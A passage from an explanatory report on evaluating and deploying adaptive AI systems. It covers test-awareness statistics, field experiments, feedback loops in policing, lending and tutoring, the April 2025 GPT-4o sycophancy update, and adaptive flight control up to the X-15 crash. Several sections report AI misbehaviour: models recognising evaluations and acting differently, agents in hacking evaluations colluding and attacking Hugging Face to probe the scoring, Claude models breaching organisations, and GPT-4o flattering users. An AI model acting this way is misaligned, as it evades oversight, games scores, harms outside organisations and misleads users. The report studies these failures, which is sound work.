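misbehaviour rate in the test / misbehaviour rate in use = (1 − r) / (1 − s).

With r = 80% and s = 20%, the rate measured in testing is a quarter of the rate in use. The developer would therefore need four times as many trials, 120,000 instead of 30,000, to support a bound of 1 in 10,000 in use. If the model recognises every test, no number of trials is enough. The value of r is hard to establish because Li and colleagues' method measures whether a model recognises a test when asked.

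*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

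### Tests that reach real systems

Li and colleagues mention that recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, if it concludes that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. Such behaviour is harmless only if the test is isolated from the outside world, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed tests that were not isolated.

According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out an attack earlier that month on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had been taking part in an evaluation of their hacking abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one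 another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). It later halted its external hacking evaluations (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, August 2026).

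A breach harms outsiders and also makes the test results hard to interpret. Agents that exchange messages are not independent trials, so 1,200 of them may provide much less evidence than 1,200 separate runs would. METR also judged that the attack was mainly meant to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked. A score from such a run may reflect what the agents learned about the scoring instead of the ability the developers wanted to measure.

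Developers therefore need to test isolation like any other claim about a system. Before a run, they can try to reach outside systems from within the test environment and confirm that every attempt fails. During the run, they can use a monitor that the agents can't influence to record any outside contact and stop the test. By the rule of three, a hundred runs without a breach are still consistent with breaches in up to 3% of runs. That limit applies only to the models and tasks tested, because a more capable model may get out of an environment that contained earlier ones.

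### Experiments in the field

If tests before release leave this much unknown, developers have to learn the rest while the system is in use, with as little harm as possible. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes tests before release as valuable but unable to account for real-world dynamics. It also reports that practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on methods such as field studies.

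The safest experiment is shadow running. The new version receives the same live inputs as the old one, but only the old version's outputs take effect. This tests the new version on the real mix of inputs, including ones the developers didn't plan for. To compare accuracy, people need to label only the cases where the versions disagree, because cases where both give the same answer don't affect the difference. Suppose the versions disagree on 400 of 10,000 cases, and the labels show that the new version is right in 230, the old one in 150 and neither in 20. The new version is more accurate by (230 − 150) / 10,000 = 0.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.4.

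Shadow running can't show how people react to the new version's outputs. In a medical chat, the user's second message depends on the first reply. If the old version asked about a headache and the new one would have asked about a rash, the user's next message will be about the headache. A shadow test of the models in Bean and colleagues' trial would not have shown whether users followed the models' advice.

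In a staged release, developers give the new version a small share of real use and increase that share if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a product handles a million requests a day, and an update causes a serious failure once in 10,000 requests. If 1% of requests go to the update, it will cause about three failures in three days, with a 95% chance of at least one. A full release would have caused about 300 in the same time. But some problems appear only at scale. In the invented taxi example, eight cars could never have created a queue for the 20 remote helpers, even in a power cut. Developers also can't separate the update's effect from other changes if they only compare this week with last week.

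Randomised comparison solves that problem, because chance decides who gets which version and both versions are used in the same week, but it needs many cases. The Kenyan trial's central estimate was five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size, from 2.0% to 1.5%, a trial needs about 10,800 independent patients in each group, more than twice as many as this one had. For rarer events such as deaths and hospital stays, Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations in which a trial needs more than 100,000 patients.

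A fair comparison also requires that one person's treatment not affect another's outcome. In Kenya, clinicians in the two groups worked side by side, and those with the tool may have passed on what they learned from it, which would make its effect look smaller than it is. In a marketplace, the comparison can instead exaggerate the effect. Suppose 120 people request a ride and only 100 drivers are available. A new matching program handles half the requests and claims drivers faster than the old one. All 60 of its passengers get a ride, but only 40 of the other 60 do. That is 100% against 67%, yet if the company used the new program for everyone, 100 of the 120 people would get a ride, the same number as without it.

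A switchback experiment avoids this by giving everyone in a city the same version during each period and choosing that version at random. Lyft has used this design for its matching. It recovers the effect on the whole market if one period doesn't affect the next. Some spillover is likely, because the old program leaves drivers in different places than the new one would have. Analysts can reduce its influence by leaving out the start of each period. If the market takes 20 minutes to settle, they lose a third of the data with hourly periods and a twelfth with four-hour periods. But longer periods reduce the sample size, which is closer to the number of periods than to the number of rides. Two weeks contain 336 one-hour periods and only 84 four-hour ones, so a single rainy evening can distort the result more when periods are longer.

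Switchbacks don't work well when people learn from the system. In Korom and colleagues' study, the share of visits in which a clinician's first entries would have triggered a red warning fell from 45% to 35% in the group with the tool. The clinicians had apparently learned to avoid the mistakes that caused the warnings. If they had used the tool every other day, they would have kept these habits on the days without it. Agweyu and colleagues assigned each clinician to one version for the whole study for a similar reason.

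Whatever its design, a trial covers a limited period and tests a tool as it was at the time. The Kenyan trial followed patients for 14 days, which is too short to show whether clinicians lose some of their own skill after relying on such a tool for years. Agweyu and colleagues also limit their result to one version of GPT-4o and regard it as a benchmark for its time, so an updated model would need to be tested again.

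## What happens when a system learns from data it has itself shaped?

In ordinary use, people's responses to one version of a system often become training data for the next, which creates a feedback loop.

The simplest loop arises when a system's decisions determine which outcomes it can learn from. A lender, for example, doesn't find out whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. Researchers call the outcomes that are observed selective labels. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) gives two more examples. Employers see job performance only for the people they hired, and courts learn about reoffending only from the prisoners they released.

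With selective labels, new data correct some mistakes but not others. Suppose a lender accepts any group of applicants with an estimated repayment rate of at least 80%. It makes ten loans to people in a new line of work, whose true rate is 90%, but by bad luck only seven repay. The lender now estimates their rate at 70%, so it turns the group away and never gets the data that would prove it wrong. About 7% of lenders making ten such loans would see seven or fewer repaid and make the same mistake.

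Now suppose the true rate is 70% and nine of the ten repaid by good luck. The lender keeps lending, defaults come in, and the estimate falls towards the truth. Over time, the errors that remain are mostly underestimates. The lender can't find them in its own records, which may show an excellent repayment rate among the customers it accepted.

### Patrols and crime records

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will occur so that police can send officers there. Officers record the crimes they find, and those records go into the next forecast. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) examined this loop using an algorithm published by PredPol, a large American supplier. The algorithm treats crimes somewhat like earthquakes, which can set off aftershocks nearby, so a recorded crime temporarily raises the forecast for the same place.

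The study used real drug-crime records from the police in Oakland, California. According to HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, they covered 2010 and 2011 and included incidents that did not lead to an arrest. Lum and Isaac estimated actual drug use from a national health survey and an artificial population with Oakland's demographics. The patrols were hypothetical, since Oakland's police had turned down predictive policing, as Motherboard's *Minority Retort* reported.

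Police had recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in two clusters of largely poor, non-white neighbourhoods as elsewhere, although estimated drug use was fairly even across the city. Using these records, the algorithm would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. The hypothetical patrols added nothing to the records, so this first result involved no feedback loop.

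To simulate a loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the data. The gap between the forecasts for the targeted places and those for the rest then kept growing. Because the 20% was assumed, the simulation shows how the algorithm would respond to such an effect, but not how large the effect is in a real city. The Markup (2021) noted that few independent studies of such software existed, because the companies had not released their raw data.

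Ensign and colleagues explained the loop with a simple model. An officer visits one of two areas each day, and the choice works like drawing a ball from an urn that contains one ball for each past crime record. If the officer discovers a crime, a ball of that area's colour goes into the urn. With nₐ and n_b records so far, and chances λₐ and λ_b of discovering a crime on a visit, the expected share of new records from area B is

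n_b λ_b / (nₐ λₐ + n_b λ_b).

Suppose police divide their visits between areas A and B in proportion to each area's recorded crimes, and a visit uncovers a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% in B. If both areas start with the same number of records, 52.4% of new records come from B, which matches its true share of crime. But once B has 52.4% of all records, it also gets 52.4% of the visits, and its share of new records rises to 54.8%. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run practically all visits go to B. If the two areas have equal crime rates, the split settles at a random value that depends on the starting records and early luck.

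B's share can grow very slowly. If each area starts with 50 records, it takes about 7,200 records on average for the share to reach 60%, and more than a trillion to reach 90%. The share grows faster if crime rates differ more or if the software discards old records, which would otherwise slow the change. Both were true in a simulation with figures from Oakland, where one area had an estimated 3.69 drug crimes a day and another 2.82. The first area's correct share of patrols was 56.7%, but the share it received approached 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

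Residents' crime reports weaken the loop, because they come in from both areas wherever the officer goes. If reported and discovered crimes count equally and both reflect true crime rates, the model's formula gives the first area about 60% of patrols, close to the correct 56.7%. The extreme result therefore requires patrols to be the main source of records, which is more plausible for drug use than for burglary, since victims usually report burglaries.

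Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction that leaves the software unchanged. If officers spend 90% of their days in A, the department discards 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in B. The expected number of records kept is proportional to 0.9 × 0.1 × λₐ for A and 0.1 × 0.9 × λ_b for B, so the difference in patrols cancels out. In simulations of PredPol, this brought the patrols close to the correct split. With equal crime rates, however, the department would discard 82% of the crimes it discovered. The correction also assumes that officers are equally good at finding crime in both areas, and Ensign and colleagues warn that it may fail otherwise.

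### When a forecast changes the outcome

Patrols in the urn model change which crimes the police record, but a system can also change the outcomes themselves. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges an applicant a high interest rate because it expects a default. The higher payments then make a default more likely. The paper calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts.

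In their framework, a model with parameters θ produces its own distribution of data, D(θ). In the notation used earlier for expected error, the model's performative risk is

PR(θ) = err(f_θ, D(θ)).

A model's performative risk is its risk on the data it would produce. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data it produces, so retraining it on that data returns the same model.

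A stable prediction can differ from the optimal one, as Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin. The same mathematics can describe loans. Suppose a bank predicts a repayment rate of 50% + θ for people with a good credit record and 50% − θ for people with a poor one. It offers better terms to the first group, which helps them repay, so the actual rates are 50% + (20% + 0.2θ) for the first group and 50% − (20% + 0.2θ) for the second. The stable value of θ is 0.2/(1 − 0.2) = 25%, at which the bank correctly predicts rates of 75% and 25%.

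The optimal value is 0.2/(1 − 0.4) = 33.3%. The bank now predicts 83.3% and 16.7%, while the actual rates are 76.7% and 23.3%. These predictions are wrong on average, yet the expected squared error falls from 0.1875 to 0.1833, because more extreme repayment rates make individual outcomes easier to predict. The bank gains accuracy partly by causing more defaults among people with poor records. The value is optimal only for the bank's chosen loss, which leaves out the borrowers' interests.

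Repeated retraining can reach a stable point, where the forecast matches the average outcome it produces. Suppose a shop forecasts a product's monthly sales in thousands and gives the product more shelf space when the forecast is high, so that average sales are 1 + 0.5 × the forecast. Each month the shop uses last month's average as its new forecast. If the first forecast is 0, the next four are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and each round halves the remaining distance to 2. A forecast of 2 is stable because it produces average sales of 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.

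If the factor is 1.2 instead of 0.5, the forecasts are 1, 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and they keep growing until the shop runs out of shelf space or customers. Each forecast looks reasonable given the latest sales figures. Even with a factor below 1, the forecasts can take a long time to settle. Removing 99% of the initial distance takes 7 rounds with a factor of 0.5 and 44 with 0.9.

Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this condition. Retraining converges to a unique stable point if

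ε · β / γ < 1.

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data distribution can move per unit of change in the parameters. β limits how quickly the slope of the loss function can change, and γ is the least amount by which the loss function must curve upwards. For the squared error of a single forecast, β and γ are equal, so the condition becomes ε < 1. The shop meets this condition when the factor is 0.5 but not when it is 1.2. The theorem also applies when people adjust their behaviour to get a better credit score.

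A forecast can also make itself wrong. Suppose an app predicts whether a road will be jammed, and drivers avoid the road if it predicts a jam. The road is then empty, so the retrained app predicts light traffic, drivers return, and the road jams the next day. This follows another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, in which no stable point exists and retraining alternates forever.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this research, describes a version of retraining that limits the size of each change. This helps when forecasts overshoot. If each retraining multiplies a forecast's distance from the stable point by −1.2, the forecasts swing above and below that point by a growing amount. Moving only halfway to each new estimate changes the factor to −0.1, and the forecasts settle quickly. If the factor is +1.2, the same halfway step reduces it only to 1.1, and the forecasts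 still move further from the stable point.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the theory to systems that update continuously. Regret is the extra loss an algorithm accumulates compared with the best fixed model in hindsight. The paper's main result is that an algorithm converges to performative stability if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Plain retraining in the traffic example does not meet this condition, because its regret grows by the same amount every day.

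A developer can't conclude that a model is good just because retraining no longer changes it. Perdomo and colleagues show that such stable models are close to optimal ones if the model's effect on the data is weak enough and the loss function is well behaved. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

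OpenAI trains updates to ChatGPT partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also included more recent data and changes to the use of memory.

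Before release, OpenAI's automated tests generally gave good results, and the small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or the users' own interests. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called that decision wrong.

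The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model's behaviour did not meet its expectations. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI could establish these events from its own records, but it was less certain about the cause. In its first statement, quoted in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said plainly that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May was more cautious, giving an "early assessment" that changes which had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem in combination. OpenAI believed that these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which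 had kept sycophancy in check, and that user ratings had probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it did so broadly. Removing the changes one at a time could have settled the question, but the account describes no such experiment.

An invented example shows how individually harmless changes could combine in this way. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If approval has weight w, the totals are 8 + 5w and 6 + 9w, so the flattering answer scores higher once w exceeds 0.5. If w starts at 0.3, one change that adds 0.15 is harmless, but two such changes raise it to 0.6, and training begins to favour flattery.

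The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this because OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs ratings among their measures, and the update had also used such ratings as a reward. A model that had learned to win approval would be expected to score well whether or not its answers were better. The rollback came too soon to show whether the loop would have continued. It might have done so if, for example, users who disliked flattery had left and stopped contributing ratings.

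### A tutor that underestimates its students

Kamalov, Sulieman and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic drift in generative adaptive learning*, studied a slower feedback loop in a simulated tutoring program. The program estimates each student's ability and sets tasks to match, and a language model grades the answers. The model sometimes rejects correct answers from students who write non-standard English. The program then underestimates these students' ability and sets easier tasks, from which they learn less.

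In a simplified version of the model, the harm has a threshold. Let q be the share of correct answers that the grader rejects, p the success rate the tutor aims for, and s the success rate at which tasks are too easy to teach anything. Since the tutor sees only a share 1 − q of the real successes, it makes tasks easier until the real success rate is p/(1 − q). Learning stops when this reaches s, which happens at

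q* = 1 − p/s.

With the default settings, p is 50% and s is about 52.1%, so the threshold is 4%. Affected students get easier work but still progress below this threshold, while above it they gradually lose ability because the model includes forgetting. The threshold is this low because the model treats a success rate of 52.1% as already too easy, an assumption about learning that Kamalov and colleagues did not test on students.

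The full simulation followed 10,000 artificial students over 100 tasks. The grader made errors only when grading a fifth of them, who started with the same average ability as the rest. Students now learned gradually less as tasks became less suitable, so the gap between the groups grew faster at higher error rates but did not jump at 4%. The table shows the gap in ability gained, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the ordinary tutor and for a tutor with the researchers' remedy.

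| Correct answers rejected | Gap, ordinary tutor | Gap with remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.013 | 0.000 |
| 5% | 0.037 | 0.002 |
| 10% | 0.089 | 0.011 |
| 20% | 0.206 | 0.043 |
| 30% | 0.306 | 0.089 |

The result depends strongly on how the tutor estimates ability. When a neural network made the estimates, a gap in learning appeared only at an error rate of about 15%. At lower rates, the tutor still underestimated the affected students and gave them easier tasks. A school that checked only students' final ability would miss this, even though the tutor's estimate might determine which course a student could take next.

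The remedy identifies students whose estimated level stays well below that of their classmates for five tasks, and gives them a task slightly above that level. If they pass, it raises the estimate to the task's level. Setting tasks of random difficulty 10% of the time only reduced a gap of 0.038 to 0.035, because the same faulty grader marks the random tasks and the tutor then returns to its low estimate. The targeted remedy works better because a single recorded pass can undo several wrongly recorded failures.

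Students failed about half of the extra tasks. The researchers therefore ran a version in which a failure stopped all learning for the next five tasks and lowered the tutor's estimate further. At a 5% error rate, this change reduced the affected students' final ability from 0.972 to 0.947, still higher than the 0.884 they reached without the remedy. But the simulated grader never accepts a wrong answer. When the researchers tested three real language models, one accepted 25% to 30% of wrong answers. With such a grader, the remedy could promote students who had not mastered the material.

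That test also only weakly supports the 5% error rate. It used 40 correct answers, each written in both standard and second-language English. One model rejected two of the second-language versions after accepting the standard ones, and the other two models rejected none. For 95% of the answers, the first model's confidence was lower on the second-language version, which suggests a real bias, but two rejections are too few to estimate its size.

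Kamalov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown this loop in a real tutoring platform, where teachers and other assessments could interrupt it. They say the policing loop has been shown in deployed systems, but they cite Ensign and colleagues, who demonstrated it only in a mathematical model and in simulations.

### What it costs to break the loop

A lender can learn how some of the applicants it would normally reject would repay by accepting a few of them at random. Suppose it has 10,000 applicants, accepts 6,000 and lends to a random 5% of the other 4,000. It earns €100 from each loan that is repaid and loses €1,000 on each default. If 80% of these 200 borrowers repay, the lender loses an average of €120 per loan, or €24,000 in total.

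In return, the lender learns the repayment rate among rejected applicants to within about 5.5 percentage points. It may also find a group it should have accepted. If a quarter of the rejected applicants share some feature and 95% of them would repay, lending to all 1,000 people in that group would earn €45,000. But only about 50 of the extra loans would go to that group, too few to be confident that lending to it is profitable, so the lender would have to repeat the experiment. The experiment also harms borrowers who default. In medicine or parole decisions, a random choice could put people in danger, so developers may have to limit such experiments to cases where the right decision is unclear.

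In the next training set, each extra loan should also count 20 times as much as an ordinary loan, because it represents 20 rejected applicants. If 95% of the 6,000 regular borrowers repay, the unweighted data give a repayment rate of 94.5%, while the weighted data give the correct rate for all applicants, 89%. However, the weights reduce precision. Measured by effective sample size, as with the wildlife photos earlier, these 6,200 loans are only about as informative as 1,160 loans to randomly chosen applicants. As with the snow photos, weights can't help with kinds of applicant that the lender never accepts.

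Another option is to keep a random group of users on an older version or a simple rule, so the new system does not directly shape their data. A change that appears mainly in one group probably comes from the system rather than the outside world. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) treats detecting drift caused by predictions as a separate problem. With a million users, holding out 1% would be enough to detect a change of about 0.6 percentage points in a monthly departure rate of 5%. But the company has to maintain two versions, and the held-out users miss any improvements. The new system may also affect them indirectly, as in the ride-hailing example.

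Slower signals can replace some immediate ratings. A chat company could ask users a week later whether the advice had helped, by which time flattery may be less persuasive. But if only 5% reply, collecting the 670 answers needed to detect a fall from 90% to 87% takes 13,400 conversations and at least a week. The people who reply may also differ from those who don't, so the company again has selective labels. Some slow signals can also mislead. A user may return every day because the assistant is useful or because he has become dependent on its approval, and a count of visits doesn't distinguish the two.

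## How can adaptation itself make a system worse?

Misleading user feedback can make an adaptive system worse, but so can a faulty rule for turning data into changes, even when the data are accurate. Aircraft engineers encountered the second problem early because they were flying self-adjusting controllers by the 1960s.

### A controller that follows a model

An aileron, the flap on a wing that makes an aircraft roll, has less effect in thin air than near the ground. An autopilot multiplies its inputs by numbers called gains, and gains that suit one altitude can be too low or too high at another. Engineers can prepare a table of gains for every speed and altitude if they have accurate aerodynamic data. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the US Air Force showed in 1956 that a controller could in theory find its own gains.

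In one common design, engineers write down a reference model, a formula for how they would like the aircraft to respond. The controller then changes its gains until the aircraft behaves like the model. *Adaptive Control Lectures* (2024) uses the example of rolling, where the roll rate p changes according to

dp/dt = L_p · p + L_δ · δ.

Here δ is the aileron angle, L_p describes how the air damps the roll, and L_δ is the effectiveness of the ailerons. The engineers don't know the last two exactly. Suppose the pilot commands a roll rate r, the controller sets δ = k · r − K · p, and the reference model is dp_m/dt = a · (r − p_m), with a positive. If e = p − p_m is the difference between the aircraft and the model, a standard adaptation law is

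dk/dt = −γ · e · r and dK/dt = γ · e · p,

where γ sets the speed of adaptation. For example, suppose the pilot has asked for 10 degrees per second and the model has reached 10, but the aircraft is rolling at only 8, so e = −2. With γ = 0.01, k rises by 0.2 per second and K falls by 0.16 per second. Both changes increase the aileron angle, so the aircraft catches up.

There is a short proof that this works. Let k* and K* be the gains that would make the aircraft match the model perfectly, and define

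V = e² + (L_δ/γ) · [ (k − k*)² + (K − K*)² ].

If the ailerons work in the expected direction, V is never negative, and the adaptation law gives dV/dt = −2a · e². V therefore never increases, so the error and both gains stay bounded, and the error shrinks to zero for any bounded command. The proof works for any constant L_p and L_δ, but it assumes that the equation for p is complete and that nothing else disturbs the aircraft.

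### How a stable controller becomes unstable

By 1980 researchers had proofs of this kind for a family of adaptive controllers. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) showed how easily the guarantees could fail. The proofs required the designer to know, roughly speaking, how many stages of delay separate the control from the output. Real machines always have additional fast dynamics, such as a wing that flexes or a valve that takes a moment to open, and designers leave most of these out of their models.

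The controller in the counterexample assumes a system with a single lag of one second. The actual system has a second part that responds about 15 times faster:

output = [ 2 / (s + 1) ] · [ 229 / (s² + 30s + 229) ] · input.

In this notation, 1/(s + 1) is the one-second lag, and the right-hand bracket is the part the controller does not account for. That part's own motion dies away within a fraction of a second, so it looks harmless.

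The ignored part matters once the feedback gain K becomes large. Without it, the system is stable for every positive K, and more feedback only makes it respond faster. With it, the system's behaviour depends on the roots of

s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458K = 0.

By Routh's criterion, a standard test for such equations, the system is stable only if 31 × 259 is greater than 229 + 458K, so K must stay below about 17. Above that limit, the fast part delays the corrections so much that they make an oscillation grow.

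Rohrs and colleagues started their simulations at K = 0.65, far below the limit, and set γ to 1. In one run the command was zero and a constant disturbance of 3 was added to the output. The reference model's output was then zero, so the error e equalled the measured output, and the adaptation law became dK/dt = e². A square is never negative, so K could only rise. It would have stopped rising if the error had reached zero, but a controller of this kind can reduce a constant disturbance without removing it. At a given K the remaining error is about 3/(1 + 2K). From these two formulas one can estimate the course of the drift:

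| Feedback gain K | Remaining error | Time since start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 1.30 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 24 seconds |
| 10 | 0.14 | 171 seconds |
| 17 | 0.09 | 794 seconds |

The error keeps shrinking up to the limit, so an engineer who watched only the error would think the controller was still improving. In the simulation, the output settled for a long time while the gain grew, and then the system became unstable.

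Reducing the disturbance delays the failure but doesn't prevent it. The time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output. By the same estimate, a disturbance of 0.3 would cause instability after about 22 hours, too late for an afternoon's test to detect.

The system became unstable faster, within 20 seconds, when the command included an oscillation at 16.1 radians per second (about 2.6 cycles per second). At that frequency the one-second lag and the fast part together delay the output by half a cycle, so a correction pushes in the wrong direction. A slightly larger oscillation at half that frequency did no harm as part of the command, but an oscillation at the lower frequency also made the gain drift until the system failed when it was applied as a disturbance. With a constant command, none of the systems withstood an oscillating disturbance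 at any frequency that Rohrs and colleagues tried.

Constant commands are a problem because they contain too little information. With a command of 1, the gains k = 1.5 and K = 1 produce a steady output of 1, but so do k = 17.5 and K = 17. Steady data can't distinguish the first pair, which is safe, from the second, which is at the edge of instability, so a small disturbance can push the gains from one to the other. Karl Johan Åström, who wrote a commentary for the same journal issue, described these pairs as a line of equilibrium points along which the gains drift. A command that varies enough, mostly at low frequencies, provides the missing information, but someone then has to keep moving the aircraft for that purpose alone.

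Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers should use the published algorithms only where they could guarantee stable control some other way, possibly by switching to a known backup controller. In a commentary, Åström accepted the phenomenon but pointed out that several practical systems already had protections. These systems monitored whether the input was informative enough and, if it wasn't, added small test movements or switched adaptation off.

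### Dead zones, leakage and bounds

Engineers have three simple repairs for the drift, and each works in the example above.

A dead zone stops adaptation when the error is small, on the assumption that small errors are mostly noise. If the controller ignores errors below 0.3, K stops at 4.5, leaving a permanent error of 3/(1 + 9) = 0.3. The dead zone also has to be wide enough for the disturbances that occur. A width of 0.3 protects against constant disturbances up to about 10.5, but a larger disturbance still drives K past 17.

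Leakage, which control engineers call σ-modification, continuously pulls the gain back towards a safe value. If that value is zero, the law in the example becomes

dK/dt = e² − σ · K.

With σ = 0.1, K settles at 2.5, where the upward push from the error, (3/6)² = 0.25, equals the downward pull of 0.1 × 2.5. However, the controller also loses good gains. When the disturbance ends and the error is zero, only the pull remains, and K halves about every seven seconds. A common variant makes the leakage proportional to the size of the error, so that a controller that is working well keeps its gains.

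Bounds keep gains within a chosen range. If K may not exceed 10, it climbs to 10 and stays there. This is the most direct protection, but the designer has to know that 10 is safe. The true limit of 17 depends on the fast dynamics the designer left out, so the bound has to come from tests or a cautious guess. If it is too low, the controller can't adapt to a change that requires a higher gain.

### The loss of X-15-3

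The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968, reaching 354,200 feet on one flight. One of the three aircraft, X-15-3, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96. Unlike the law above, it raised its gain until the control surfaces began to oscillate slightly, then held the gain at a level that kept the oscillation below a preset size. With the gain this high, the aircraft closely followed a reference model with a lag of half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll.

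The controller performed well for years. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky report in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* that pilots generally rated X-15-3 as good as or better than the two aircraft with fixed gains, especially during re-entry, when flight conditions changed fastest. NASA found that the aircraft responded almost identically across nearly all aerodynamic conditions, even though the designers had not needed accurate aerodynamic data.

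It also listed two drawbacks. Pilot commands and stray signals could lower the gain at the wrong time. The gain could also rise above its critical value, and slack in the mechanical parts and electrical saturation then made the aircraft's motions grow. One of the listed strengths also had a downside. The adaptive gain compensated for electronic components that failed in flight, which kept the aircraft flying but was partly why pilots generally didn't notice the failures.

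On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took X-15-3 up on its 65th flight. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight, which launched at 10:30:07, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. A minute in, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experiment on the right wingtip began to arc, which disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Adams reported malfunction lights for his flight computer and instruments, and later the loss of his pitch and roll dampers. Ground control kept telling him he was on course. At 10:34:01 he reported a spin. After three turns he came out of it in an inverted dive, but at 10:34:37 the MH-96 went into an oscillation that swung the control surfaces to their limits as fast as they could move. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds later, and Adams died.

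The oscillation caused the loads that destroyed the aircraft, but it followed a long series of earlier problems. The experiment had flown on an X-15 before, at lower altitudes and without incident, and NASA (2015) reports that designers assumed it would be safe in all conditions. They didn't know that its commercial motor contained a high-voltage component that would arc in thin air. Barshi and colleagues name the lack of environmental testing as an underlying cause. They say the immediate cause was that neither the aircraft's design nor ground control warned the pilot. They think Adams could very likely have recovered if ground control had aborted the mission when it had clear signs of malfunction.

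They also point to the main attitude instrument, which had two display modes. The evidence suggests that Adams flew as if it were in one mode when it was in the other. He had switched to manual control of the small rockets that steer the aircraft in thin air, and he apparently forgot to disengage the MH-96, as the procedure required. Disengaging it would probably have prevented the final oscillation. Engineers had known that the controller tended to oscillate at or near maximum gain. Each subsystem's faults had seemed harmless on their own.

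Dydek and colleagues give the controller a larger role. They built a computer model of the aircraft and the MH-96 and represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and went into a spin, and the controller's gain began to oscillate. When they replaced the MH-96 with a modern controller based on a reference model, the simulated aircraft recovered from the same failure and completed the manoeuvre.

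When a control surface is already at its limit, it can't move further, so the error persists and a simple adaptation law keeps changing the gains. The modern controller has an advantage because it calculates how much of the error comes from this limit and adapts only to the rest. But Dydek and colleagues go too far when they conclude that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with it. They had no flight recordings from the accident, and they assumed the 80% loss. They used a second automatic controller in place of the pilot, so the simulation omitted his misreading of an instrument. The simulation also failed to reproduce the excessive wing-rocking manoeuvre and the recovery from the spin. The result shows that a controller with a better adaptation law can survive one kind of failure that might have occurred.

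In *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) used reconstructed flight data and also emphasised how failures in electrical power, control and instruments affected the pilot's decisions. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) state that the accident was the only one in aerospace to that date in which a crew died in a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. Few crewed vehicles have had such a system, so this is weak evidence of how safe they are.

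NASA later used adaptation again, in a more limited form, for its Space Launch System rocket. The main controller is conventional, with fixed gains. An adaptive part strengthens the controller's response when the rocket strays too far from its path and weakens it when unwanted oscillations appear. In 2013 NASA tested the software on an F/A-18 jet in more than 100 simulated rocket trajectories.

### Networks that forget, and networks that stop learning

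A flight controller may adjust a handful of gains, while a neural network adjusts millions or billions of parameters. Many of these parameters are used for several tasks, so training the network on a new task can make it worse at an old one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

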